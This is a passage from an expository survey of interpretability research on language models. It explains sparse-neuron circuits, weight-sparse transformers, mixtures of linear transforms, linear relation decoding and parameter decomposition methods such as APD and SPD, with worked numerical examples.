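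Of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, around 200 were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, about as few units as a circuit of SAE features needed. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes meaningful quantities more likely to line up with individual neurons than with output coordinates. A better method of estimating importance closed the rest of the gap. It holds the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the current input, much as attribution graphs do.

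Their second experiment used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced 257 important neurons on this question and picked out 23 whose labels made sense, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the strength of one neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 such questions, and in most of them it was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

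This neuron does better than most features on the second opcode test, since it seems to matter for many different states. But its output always lies along the same line, so it cannot by itself turn Texas into Austin and Georgia into Atlanta. It probably helps select the relation "capital of" while other parts of the model find the city, much as a function vector selects a procedure without containing it. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

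### Training with sparse weights

Another option is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many places.

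To find the part of the model that performs a task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels (single coordinates of an attention head or the residual stream) that could still perform it when all the others were fixed at their average values. Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in two steps:

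1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the final token draws on the position of the opening mark. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the final token, where the model predicts the matching one.

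Unlike an attribution graph, this account includes how the head selects the position to copy from. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 connections in the whole model, so Gao and colleagues think someone might understand them without starting from a particular task.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. The full model made this mistake, not just the extracted circuit, which is good evidence that the model relies on this averaging.

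Other circuits may be less trustworthy. The search looks for any small set of nodes that performs the task while the rest are fixed, but the full model might perform it differently. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicates the main results and presents evidence that the extracted circuits differ from the model's true computations. A node may also serve other functions outside the task, as Gao and colleagues found for some of theirs. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* addresses this by using language models to describe individual weights across all the training data, and concludes that the weights are interpretable.

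The main drawback is that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, for both training and use. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing the size while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both, but Gao and colleagues do not expect these models to ever match the most capable ones. In an online comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train a special model as a downside that the team accepted in return for very clean circuits.

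### Neurons without a nonlinearity

A design that is easier to interpret need not be less efficient. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced the MLP layer with a large pool of neurons that have no nonlinearity. A separate gating network scores the neurons and selects eight of them for each token. The layer's output is

Σ gᵢ wᵢ_out (wᵢ_in · z)

where z is the layer's input, gᵢ is the score of a selected neuron, and wᵢ_in and wᵢ_out are the directions it reads and writes. The full layer adds up several such pools.

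Suppose z is (1, 2) and the gate selects two neurons. One has a score of 2, reads (1, 1) and writes (0, 1), so it contributes (0, 6). The other has a score of 1 and both reads and writes (1, 0), so it contributes (1, 0). The output is (1, 6). With the scores fixed, the layer is a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 2), and a person can study what it does to any input. The layer is still nonlinear, because the gate may select different neurons for a different input.

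Models with this layer predicted text at least about as well as models with standard alternatives when trained with the same computation. Adding a nonlinearity to the neurons made predictions worse, raising perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. However, current hardware favours dense layers, so equal computation does not mean equal training time.

Schug then examined a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Similar words tended to lead to similar selections of neurons, e.g. the selection for "dog" resembled those for other animals. For prompts such as "The turtle was", where the expected answer is "slow", Schug also replaced the gate's scores with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moderately shifted the prediction towards the other noun's adjective. The gate's scores resemble an opcode because they determine which transformation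 the layer applies to the operand, z. But the gate computes its scores from z, so in normal use the operand also determines the operation.

### From designed networks to ordinary ones

Weight-sparse training and Schug's layer both determine in advance what kinds of unit a network can have, much as a processor's designers choose its instruction set before anyone writes programs for it. Understanding these units helps anyone who plans to use such a network, but it helps with an ordinarily trained network only if the two work alike.

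Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. They trained "bridges" to translate activations between the models at each layer, and trained mixtures of sparse and dense layers to match the dense model's predictions. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A second example, involving colons in Python, worked less well. These results suggest that the dense model represents some of the same quantities as the sparse one, but not that it computes them in the same steps.

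Making an existing network sparse may change how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2's attention before and after further training to make it sparse, and finds a limited but above-chance correspondence. The training is intended to reorganise the computation, so the resulting circuits are not meant to describe the original model. Sparser weights may not make a network simpler. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed weights from a trained image classifier and found that the circuits for recognising each class had fewer weights but no fewer nodes. Most other measures of simplicity changed about as much in a copy that was trained further but kept all its weights.

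Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stay closer to the original network by approximating each of its weight matrices, W, as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. They look for the A and B that minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the layer's inputs, h, while limiting the number of nonzero entries. Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit. If the column is (1, 0, 2, 0) and the row is (0, 3, 0), the unit adds the first input to twice the third, and then adds three times the result to the second output. It therefore has three connections. Such units belong to the same rank-one family as the subcomponents that other researchers obtain by training, but here the connections themselves are sparse.

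Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in GPT-2 small and needed only a few thousand tokens of text for a close approximation, while a transcoder needed about a million. Circuits for four tasks also needed fewer connections at equal accuracy. Counting connections favours sparse units by design, because a dense unit in this matrix has 3,840 connections however simple its role. The count also depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. According to Arora and colleagues' argument about MLP outputs, these coordinates have no special status in an ordinary network.

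Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices was harder because the errors accumulated. Yan and colleagues had to retrain the nonzero values, which reduced the prediction loss from 3.90 to 3.44. A weight-sparse model trained on more than 100 times as much text reached about the same loss. However, the retrained weights are no longer just an approximation of GPT-2's own.

Each unit also covers only one matrix and contains no nonlinearity. Yan and colleagues found that units in the first matrix of an MLP layer interact through the nonlinearity that follows, as SAE features do.

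## Mixtures of linear transforms: units that carry one feature to another

Neurons, transcoder features and the units that Yan and colleagues extract from single weight matrices can each output only multiples of one fixed vector, so none of them can map both France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. A unit that did both would need an output direction that depends on its input. Addition is the simplest case in which this matters.

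### Addition as a table and as a rotation

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), Lindsey, Chen and colleagues complained that transcoders "shatter" a model's computation into very small pieces. Their example is the kind of feature that Ameisen and colleagues had found for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Covering every pair of final digits takes 100 such features, or 55 if each handles both orders. The features for 6 + 9 and 6 + 8 are separate units, although a person would say that both add 6.

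Suppose instead that a network places the ten digits in order around a circle, 36 degrees apart, starting with 0 at 0 degrees. Adding 6 is then a rotation of 6 × 36 = 216 degrees.

| Digit | Angle | Angle after adding 216 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 324 | 540, i.e. 180 | 5 |
| 7 | 252 | 468, i.e. 108 | 3 |
| 2 | 72 | 288 | 8 |

In coordinates, the rotation turns (x, y) into (−0.81x + 0.59y, −0.59x − 0.81y). It moves 9, at (0.81, −0.59), to the position of 5, at (−1, 0). The same four coefficients work for every digit, so ten rotations cover all 100 cases. Each rotation uses five vectors (two to read, two to write and one to detect the second number's last digit, here 6), while a lookup feature uses two. In total, the ten rotations use 50 vectors and the 100 lookup features use 200. Neither description covers carrying the 1.

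### How language models represent numbers

Real models match this idealised picture only in part. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number by its position on a line and on several circles at once. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the one with period 10 corresponds to the final digit. To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they changed the first number in an addition problem, then restored either the original activation or only the part described by the line and circles. Restoring the original activation raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34, and restoring only that part raised it by 7.21.

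Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the MLP layers in the middle of GPT-J build a representation of the sum, which later layers convert into the answer. How the middle layers combine the two numbers is still unclear. They suspect that the layers use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but could not isolate this step in the model.

Finding a circle in a network's activations doesn't prove that the network can use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every trained model they examined, and also in how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger signal at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data, but a linear classifier could predict a number's final digit from the LSTM's number vectors no better than chance. On the transformer's vectors, it scored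 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

A model may calculate without using a circular representation, even when one would work. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle, so it could answer "What month is six months after August?" by rotating halfway around. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. When they transplanted part of the activation from such questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never gave a month.

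The addition depends on the 28 neurons in layer 18 described in the previous section, which fall into groups that each compute the sum for one period. The model uses these neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. This is good evidence that a language model can apply one operation to varied operands, as the second opcode test requires. But a group of neurons performs the operation, rather than any single neuron.

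### A gate and a matrix

Lindsey and colleagues wanted units that could capture an operation like this one whole. They replace an MLP layer with a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT), which computes

f(x) = Σ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

where x is the vector entering the layer and the sum runs over all the transforms. The first factor is a gate. It reads one direction, eₜ, subtracts a threshold, bₜ, and applies a nonlinear function, φ, such as ReLU. The gate is usually zero, in which case the transform does nothing. The second factor is a matrix, stored as the product of two thin ones. Vₜ reads a limited number of directions from x, and Uₜ writes the same number of directions to the output. That number is the transform's rank.

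In the transform for "add 6", the gate would read the direction for "the second number ends in 6". Vₜ would read the two coordinates of the first number's final digit, and Uₜ would write the rotated pair to the coordinates for the answer. If the gate's strength is 1 and the first number ends in 9, the transform writes (−1, 0). If the second number ends in 4, the gate is closed and a different transform applies.

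A mixture could also use fewer units by blending transforms, since the gate's strength multiplies the matrix. Any rotation is a blend of two of no turn, a half turn, and a quarter turn in either direction. To add 6, the network would take 0.81 of the half turn and 0.59 of the clockwise quarter turn. For the digit 9, these contribute (−0.65, 0.48) and (−0.35, −0.48), which add up to (−1, 0) as before. This is the trigonometric identity that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected, and with it the network could do all 100 sums using four transforms. The mixture would be harder to interpret, though, because none of the four would be used for only one added digit.

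The mixture is trained much like a transcoder, except that the penalty applies to each transform's gate strength multiplied by the size of its matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

### Why transforms need a dictionary

A transcoder feature both represents something and computes with it. Lindsey and colleagues instead describe transforms as "purely computational objects" that connect the representations in one layer to those in the next. We learn nothing about a particular input from "rotate by 216 degrees" until we know what is being rotated, so they intend researchers to use transforms with a separate dictionary of representations, for example from one SAE before the layer and another after it.

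If feature A in the first SAE writes direction w_A, and feature C in the second reads direction r_C, then a transform with gate strength g carries

g × z_A × (r_C · UVw_A)

from A to C, where z_A is A's strength. The part in brackets depends only on trained weights, as it does for a pair of transcoder features. The difference is that one transform can connect many pairs: A to C, B to D and so on. A description in these terms resembles "add 6 to 9", with the operation and the operand named separately. It also inherits the weaknesses of SAEs, including the possibility that A and C are not the variables the network uses.

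Lindsey and colleagues hope that transforms will also help with concepts too rare for an SAE to have learned. Combining 1,000 common features with 100 common transforms gives 100,000 possibilities, and these may account for some of what an SAE fails to reconstruct. They had not yet tried this when they published their results, which they call preliminary.

### Tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer model

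On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, mixing transforms of different ranks worked better than using a single rank with the same number of parameters. For every transform of rank 512, the best version had two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and 16 of rank 32, so each rank gets about the same share of the weights. Together, these 31 transforms have roughly as many weights as 2,600 transcoder features.

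At the same L0, the mixtures had a much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same number of parameters. Even the smallest mixtures did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation (32 times as many parameters and 32 times as many training steps). The performance of the largest transcoders, which had about 10 million features, seemed to be levelling off, although Lindsey and colleagues say that poor tuning may be the reason.

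These comparisons make the mixtures look better than they are, because L0 counts a transform of rank 512 as one unit, the same as a transcoder feature that reads one direction and writes one. Ten active transforms may involve thousands of directions. The mixtures do save computation, but their description is simpler only if a person can understand a whole transform as a single thing.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared Jacobians, which describe how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input, on the 18-layer research model from Ameisen and colleagues. The mixtures' Jacobians agreed with the original layer's substantially better than transcoders' did at the same L0. Larger transcoders agreed less well than smaller ones, while the mixtures' agreement stayed fairly steady with size. Part of this advantage comes from the design, because a mixture, unlike a transcoder, can respond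 along far more directions than it has active units. The result still counts against the worry that the mixtures reach their low error by computing in a way quite unlike the original layer.

### "Is", "Assistant" and "France"

Gates are about as easy to label as transcoder features. In early layers they tend to respond to particular tokens, and in later layers to more abstract properties of the text. High-rank transforms are active more often, but some still activate under clear conditions, e.g. one on full stops and one on Spanish text.

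It is much harder to say what a transform does once its gate is open. Lindsey and colleagues first listed the pairs of SAE features that each transform connects most strongly. The lists made little sense, probably because of the same accidental connections that make the fixed connections between transcoder features hard to read. They had more success with attribution graphs, where they labelled each edge with the transforms that carried it on a given prompt. Some of these transforms performed understandable computations. Many other edges ran through transforms whose gates respond to words like "is" or "Assistant", which does little to explain the operation.

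Another transform was redundant. It connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature but was itself active on "France". Ideally, the transform would be active when the text asks for a capital and would map any country to its capital. A transform that is active only on France has to handle only one country, so it is a more complex version of a transcoder feature.

The training objective does little to prevent this. One transform is active in both versions, so they have the same L0, and the penalty on matrix size favours the narrow version. A matrix that rotates the whole circle of digits has a size of √2, while one that only carries 9 to 5 has a size of 1. The main pressure towards general transforms comes from the limited number of weights, which a separate transform for each country would soon use up. If that is right, very large mixtures might split into narrow units, as transcoders do.

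### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, independently developed a similar design, the Mixture of Decoders, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference. It computes

Σ aₙ (cₙ ∗ Dz)

where z is the output of an ordinary layer of neurons, D is a matrix that all the units share, and ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each unit, or "expert", has a gate, aₙ, and a list of scaling factors, cₙ. Only a fixed number of gates are open at once. If Dz is (2, 3), an expert with factors (1, 0) contributes (2, 0) and one with factors (0.5, 2) contributes (1, 6).

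Sharing D lets every expert have full rank. For GPT-2 small, 21,490 separate matrices would need about 51 billion weights, but the shared version needs about 19 million. In four models with up to 3 billion parameters, replacing an MLP layer with such a mixture harmed predictions less than replacing it with a transcoder or a skip transcoder, however many units were active. The gates detected topics, such as news categories, about as well as transcoder features did. When Oldfield and colleagues turned up individual experts, the generated text shifted towards a common theme about as reliably as it did with transcoder features.

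This design seems less promising than MOLT for finding operations. It contains an ordinary MLP layer with as many neurons as the original, all of which can be active, so a low error is weak evidence that the experts correspond to separate operations. One expert applied a common transformation to every token, while the others added what was specific to each. An expert also acts on the outputs of neurons, so a nonlinearity lies between it and any SAE feature in the layer's input, and the connection from A to C is no longer fixed. Finally, experts can only rescale the coordinates of the shared output. To rotate a circle of digits, they would have to spread the calculation over extra coordinates for later layers to combine. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that their low-rank matrices encourage narrower and more readable roles, but they had not compared the two designs directly.

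### Relations as affine maps

Neither design establishes that a language model contains a general "capital of" operation. Some evidence for one comes from an earlier experiment that trained no replacement layer at all. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied 47 relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For each relation they looked for a single map

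LRE(s) = βWs + b

that takes the model's vector for the subject, s, at an intermediate layer to the vector from which the model predicts its answer. A map of this form, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, is called affine. W is the Jacobian of the model's own computation, averaged over eight examples of the relation. It consistently underestimated the size of changes, so they multiplied it by a constant, β, which was 2.25 in GPT-J for one set of tests.

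For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. The worst case was the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Relations whose answers are names of people or companies did worst in general, perhaps because there are too many possible answers. Agreement is higher for grammar, and *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) reports 90% for relations between forms of a word.

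Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps in reverse. They calculated what change to the vector for Miles Davis would turn "trumpet" into "guitar", made that change, and checked whether the model now predicted "guitar". For nearly all relations, such edits succeeded more often than the maps' predictions did.

One test checked whether a model encodes the true answer even when it outputs a false one. For example, when a prompt stated "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice and then began the sentence a third time, GPT-J almost always completed it with "Oslo". Applying the map for capitals to the vector for "England" typically put "London" among the top three answers. Over 11,891 prompts of this kind, the true answer ranked first in the model's output 2% of the time and in the maps' output 54% of the time.

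A map like this can give a different capital for each country, which a single "say a capital" neuron cannot. The map probably retrieves a capital that earlier layers have already looked up, because the vector for England contains facts about England by the middle layers, and maps that started from the raw word vector agreed with the model much less often. Similarly, the x86 instruction "mov eax, [ebx+8]" copies the value stored eight bytes after the address in EBX. It can fetch the same field from any record, as long as earlier code has filled in that field.

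The map is also a summary of the network rather than a part of it. It covers everything from an intermediate layer to the output, or every block from the l-th onwards in the notation of *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025). A model built from Schug's gated layers is a single affine map if one holds fixed the gate's scores, the attention proportions and the rescaling of the residual stream. A relation would therefore be affine across all its subjects if the model made the same selections for each of them. Schug's small model apparently does not. For prompts such as "The turtle was", replacing the gate's scores at the noun changed the prediction more than replacing them at the final word, so the selection of neurons itself carries some of the facts about turtles.

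### How far a transform resembles an opcode

Transforms fit the first two opcode tests better than any of the units in earlier sections. A rotation by 216 degrees is an operation rather than a value, and it applies to ten different digits. The affine maps do equally well for the relations on which they succeed. But training does not guarantee that a transform will pass these tests. The "France" transform fails the second test because it has only one operand. A transform of rank 512 that is active on every "is" might contain a dozen unrelated operations, in which case no single name would describe it.

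As in Schug's layer, the gate and the matrix receive the same vector, so training determines which part of it selects the operation and which part is the operand. The choice doesn't matter for 6 + 9, because adding 6 to 9 gives the same result as adding 9 to 6. But for the capital of France, a researcher would find one rule for all capitals if "capital" selects the operation, and a separate rule for each country if "France" does.

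*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises a more basic objection to both kinds of mixture. Their functions have a different form from the network's own weights and nonlinearities, so it is hard to trace a transform back to the parameters that implement it. Someone who found a faulty "capital of" transform would not know which of the model's weights to edit. They also couldn't be sure that the transform would still describe the model on text unlike the text used to train the transform.

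## Splitting the weights of small networks into mechanisms

If the pieces of a network are pieces of its own weights, it is clear which weights implement each piece. Yan and colleagues split the weights one matrix at a time. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed pieces that can extend through the whole network. They write all of its weights as one vector and define a mechanism as another vector of the same length. They look for a set of these vectors, called parameter components, that add up to the original.

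A network with the four weights (5, 0, 2, −1) could be split into the components (3, 0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0, −1), which share the first weight. A list of neurons can't represent this overlap, because it assigns each weight to one neuron. Braun and colleagues give the example of a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact might depend on slight adjustments to many neurons in several layers, but these adjustments would still form a single vector. Removing that vector should change the output when the model uses the fact, but not otherwise.

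There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, so Braun and colleagues set three requirements:

1. Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
2. Minimality: as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the output on any one input.
3. Simplicity: each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

A single component containing all the weights would meet the first two requirements but explain nothing, so the third is necessary. A list of neurons meets the first, but it is longer than necessary, and many of the neurons have several unrelated functions.

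### A loss for each requirement

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), the method in the same paper, starts with random components and trains them on a weighted sum of three losses. The faithfulness loss is

‖θ − Σ P_c‖²

where θ is the vector of the network's weights and P_c is one component.

For minimality, APD must identify which components matter on a given input. Ablating every combination of components is impractical, since even 20 components have over a million combinations. APD instead estimates each component's importance from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the input is (3, 1). The gradient with respect to the weights is also (3, 1), so the component (2, 0) gets an attribution of 3×2 + 1×0 = 6, which is exactly how much the output would fall without it. With several outputs, APD squares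 the figure for each one, averages the squares and takes the square root.

APD then adds up the components with the largest attributions and runs the network with only these weights. The minimality loss is the difference between this run's output and the original output. The researcher sets in advance the average number of components to keep per input, k, across a batch. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also compared activations inside the network, because the components might otherwise reach the right output by a different calculation.

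The simplicity loss is meant to keep the rank of each component's matrices low. Rank is a whole number, so gradient-based training cannot reduce it smoothly. APD uses a substitute,

Σ |λ|ᵖ

where the λs are the singular values of the active components' matrices (the strengths with which a matrix acts along its separate directions) and p is at most 1.

The attributions are the weak point because they are exact only if the output is a linear function of the weights. For example, if an attention head gives two positions scores of 10 and 0, the first receives 99.995% of the attention. Lowering its score to 9 changes almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero, but lowering it to 0 halves the attention it receives.

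### The shortest description of what a network does

Braun and colleagues derive minimality and simplicity from the minimum description length principle, which says that the best description of some data is the shortest one. In this case, the description has to state which components are active on an input and how strongly. Picking out one of C components takes log₂ C bits. Stating its strength takes α bits for each unit of rank, where α is the chosen precision. The length for one input is therefore

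Σ (log₂ C + α × rank)

over the active components, with each component's rank added up over all its matrices.

If C is 1,024 and α is 8, two rank-one pieces that are active together take 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits as separate components and 10 + 2 × 8 = 26 bits as one component of rank two. When only one piece is active, separate components take 18 bits and the merged component still takes 26. Merging therefore gives a shorter description on average if more than 44% of the inputs that activate either piece activate both. A rotation in a plane needs two rank-one pieces that are nearly always active together, so this rule would keep them in one component.

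The result depends on α. When α is zero, everything merges back into the original network, and as α grows, all components end up with rank one. In *41*, a podcast interview with Lee Sharkey, one of APD's developers, Filan remarked that description length is supposed to settle such choices. Sharkey replied that one still has to fix some quantities, such as the acceptable error, and that he expected a range of best trade-offs rather than a single optimum.

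### Five features in two dimensions

The first test was a toy network that squeezes five features into two dimensions and then tries to recover them. It computes

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x lists the five feature strengths and W has two rows and five columns. Suppose the columns have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle, and each entry of b is −0.31. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, then Wx is the second column, (0.31, 0.95). The network multiplies this by each column in turn.

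| Feature | Column of W | Product with (0.31, 0.95) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 1 | 0.69 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 0.31 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | −0.81 | 0 |

Feature 2 comes back in the right place but weaker than before, which could be corrected by making the columns longer. If we set every column of W except the second to zero, the output is exactly the same, because the other columns contributed only interference, which the ReLU removed.

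One such matrix for each column gives five matrices that add up to W. Each has rank one, and a single matrix is enough for any input with a single feature. Braun and colleagues therefore regard these as the network's true mechanisms, and APD found close matches for all five. Standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition can't recover all five, because they produce at most as many pieces as the rank of W, which is two.

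Each component reads one feature from the input and writes one direction in the two-dimensional space. The five directions are the ones an SAE would be used to find in the activations, so splitting the weights yields them without a separate dictionary. Braun and colleagues expect components in larger networks to leave out directions that have no effect on later layers. If they are right, the method would pick out the one direction that matters in Apollo Research's x² example.

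Researchers could also use the components to define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism for that combination. This reverses Olah's order, in which researchers first find the variables and then use them to understand the weights. Braun and colleagues describe components as steps in the network's algorithm rather than representations of the input.

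However, the toy network can't show which order is better. Each of its components corresponds to exactly one feature, so a list of its mechanisms is also a list of its features. By the opcode tests, each component has fixed operands, like a transcoder feature. Filan complained that the experiments felt "too representation-y". Sharkey shared the concern and explained that it had been harder to train networks with several computational steps and still be sure what the steps were.

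APD's components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the true columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were only 89% as long. In a larger version, with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the figures were 0.996 and 94%. Braun and colleagues suspect that this shrinkage happens because two losses conflict. In their account, each component learns small amounts of the other columns to reproduce the interference in the network's output, while the simplicity loss limits the component's size. Training the small version was also very fragile, and worked only after they calculated the attributions from the components instead of the original network.

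### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

The second test network has 100 inputs, each of which is nonzero about 1% of the time, and it learns to compute

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

for all of them with only 50 ReLU neurons. Each input has a fixed random direction in a residual stream of 1,000 numbers, and the network reads each output along the same direction. The stream already carries xᵢ, so the neurons only have to supply ReLU(xᵢ). They could compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the others. The trained network had a lower error than this, treated all 100 inputs about equally, and spread each function over several neurons.

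Braun and colleagues trained 130 components, because some always become permanently inactive. They found one component for each of the 100 functions, and each used the same neurons as the original network did for that function. To test the components, they removed random halves of them. The output usually changed little when they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those components. This is good evidence that most of the components are separable, although some also helped compute a second function.

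The results depended on k. On average one input is active at a time, so k = 1 would be a natural choice, but it made more components take on two functions each. Braun and colleagues used 1.28, which led APD to spread some functions over several components. They could judge these settings because they knew how many functions the task had, but nobody knows that number for a language model.

They also divided the 50 neurons between two layers. APD found components that spanned both layers, as the definition of a mechanism allows, but more of the components combined two functions than when all the neurons were in one layer.

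Later in 2025, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* cast doubt on what the network itself does. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap a little, typically with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. Reading one input's direction therefore also picks up traces of the others, and the neurons can reduce the error by compensating for this mixing. The paper reports that the network's advantage over the 50-function solution grew with the amount of mixing and vanished when there was none. When the researchers moved a trained network to a task without mixing, its error immediately rose to at least the level of the 50-function solution.

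This does not invalidate the ablation test, which compared the components with the network's own outputs. The components still describe how the network handles each input. But the network was meant to reproduce a common situation in real models, where many functions share a smaller number of neurons, and it probably does not. APD's success on it is therefore weak evidence that the method would work in that situation. A newer variant of the network, which has no residual stream and minimises the fourth power of the error instead of the square, seems to share its neurons in this way and would be a fairer test.

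### A network with an operation and an operand

Another of Braun and colleagues' networks, which they built by hand, is more like a processor. It takes a number, x, as the operand and four control bits as opcodes. Each bit switches on a different trigonometric function of x, which might be something like cos(2x) or sin(x), and the network outputs the sum of the functions that are on. Each function uses ten neurons, typically spread across both of the network's layers.

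APD mostly separated the four functions. A component that computes one of these functions for any x passes the first two opcode tests, unlike the components of the five-feature network. But the published result is the best of many runs, and slight changes in the settings gave very different results. Some weights also ended up in the wrong component. Since each function had its own neurons, sorting the neurons into four groups would have separated the functions more cleanly.

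### Learned importance and random ablation

APD is also expensive, because every component is as large as the network. A thousand components take a thousand times as much memory as the original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed this with a new method, SPD, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

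Each subcomponent reads one direction, v_c, and writes another, u_c. For a matrix with 1,000 columns and 50 rows, a subcomponent has 1,050 parameters instead of 50,000. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, so five subcomponents can share two dimensions. Each subcomponent has rank one, the lowest possible, so SPD needs no simplicity loss. But a mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers has to be assembled afterwards from subcomponents that are active together.

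SPD also replaces attributions with a learned score, the causal importance, g. This ranges from 0, if any amount of the subcomponent can go without affecting the output, to 1, if all of it has to stay. A tiny network attached to each subcomponent predicts g from the strength of v_c in the layer's input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.25 and r is 0.6, m is 0.25 + 0.75×0.6 = 0.7. If g is 1, m is always 1, and if g is 0, m can take any value from 0 to 1.

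One loss penalises any difference between this randomly weakened network's output and the original output. Another sums gᵖ over all subcomponents, which pushes every importance score towards zero. A score can stay low only if weakening that subcomponent leaves the output unchanged. As in APD, a faithfulness loss makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights.

The randomness rules out a kind of false account that Braun and colleagues had described. Suppose part of a network passes a two-dimensional vector on unchanged, and the vector always points in one of the five directions from the toy network. A false account could have five components, each of which copies only one direction. Any input would need only one of them, so this account seems better than the true one, in which both dimensions are always needed. The five components add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix (the matrix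 that leaves every vector unchanged), but a filler component equal to −1.5 times the identity matrix would correct the total without ever needing to be active.

If SPD happens to turn the filler fully on while the four unneeded copiers are off, the output is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 times the correct vector, so the false account fails. The random numbers have to be independent because if the filler and the four copiers were all at half strength, for example, their contributions would cancel and the error would go unnoticed. Random sampling is unlikely to try the most damaging combination among thousands of pieces, and a later version of the method deliberately searches for harmful ones.

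On the toy networks with 5 and 40 features, SPD's subcomponents matched the true columns with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and their average lengths were 99.3% and 101.0% of the correct lengths. The shrinkage disappeared because SPD penalises importance scores rather than the size of the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues also found SPD much less sensitive to its settings, partly because it doesn't require choosing k.

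### One operation for all five features

Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, I, into the middle of the five-feature network, which became

ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

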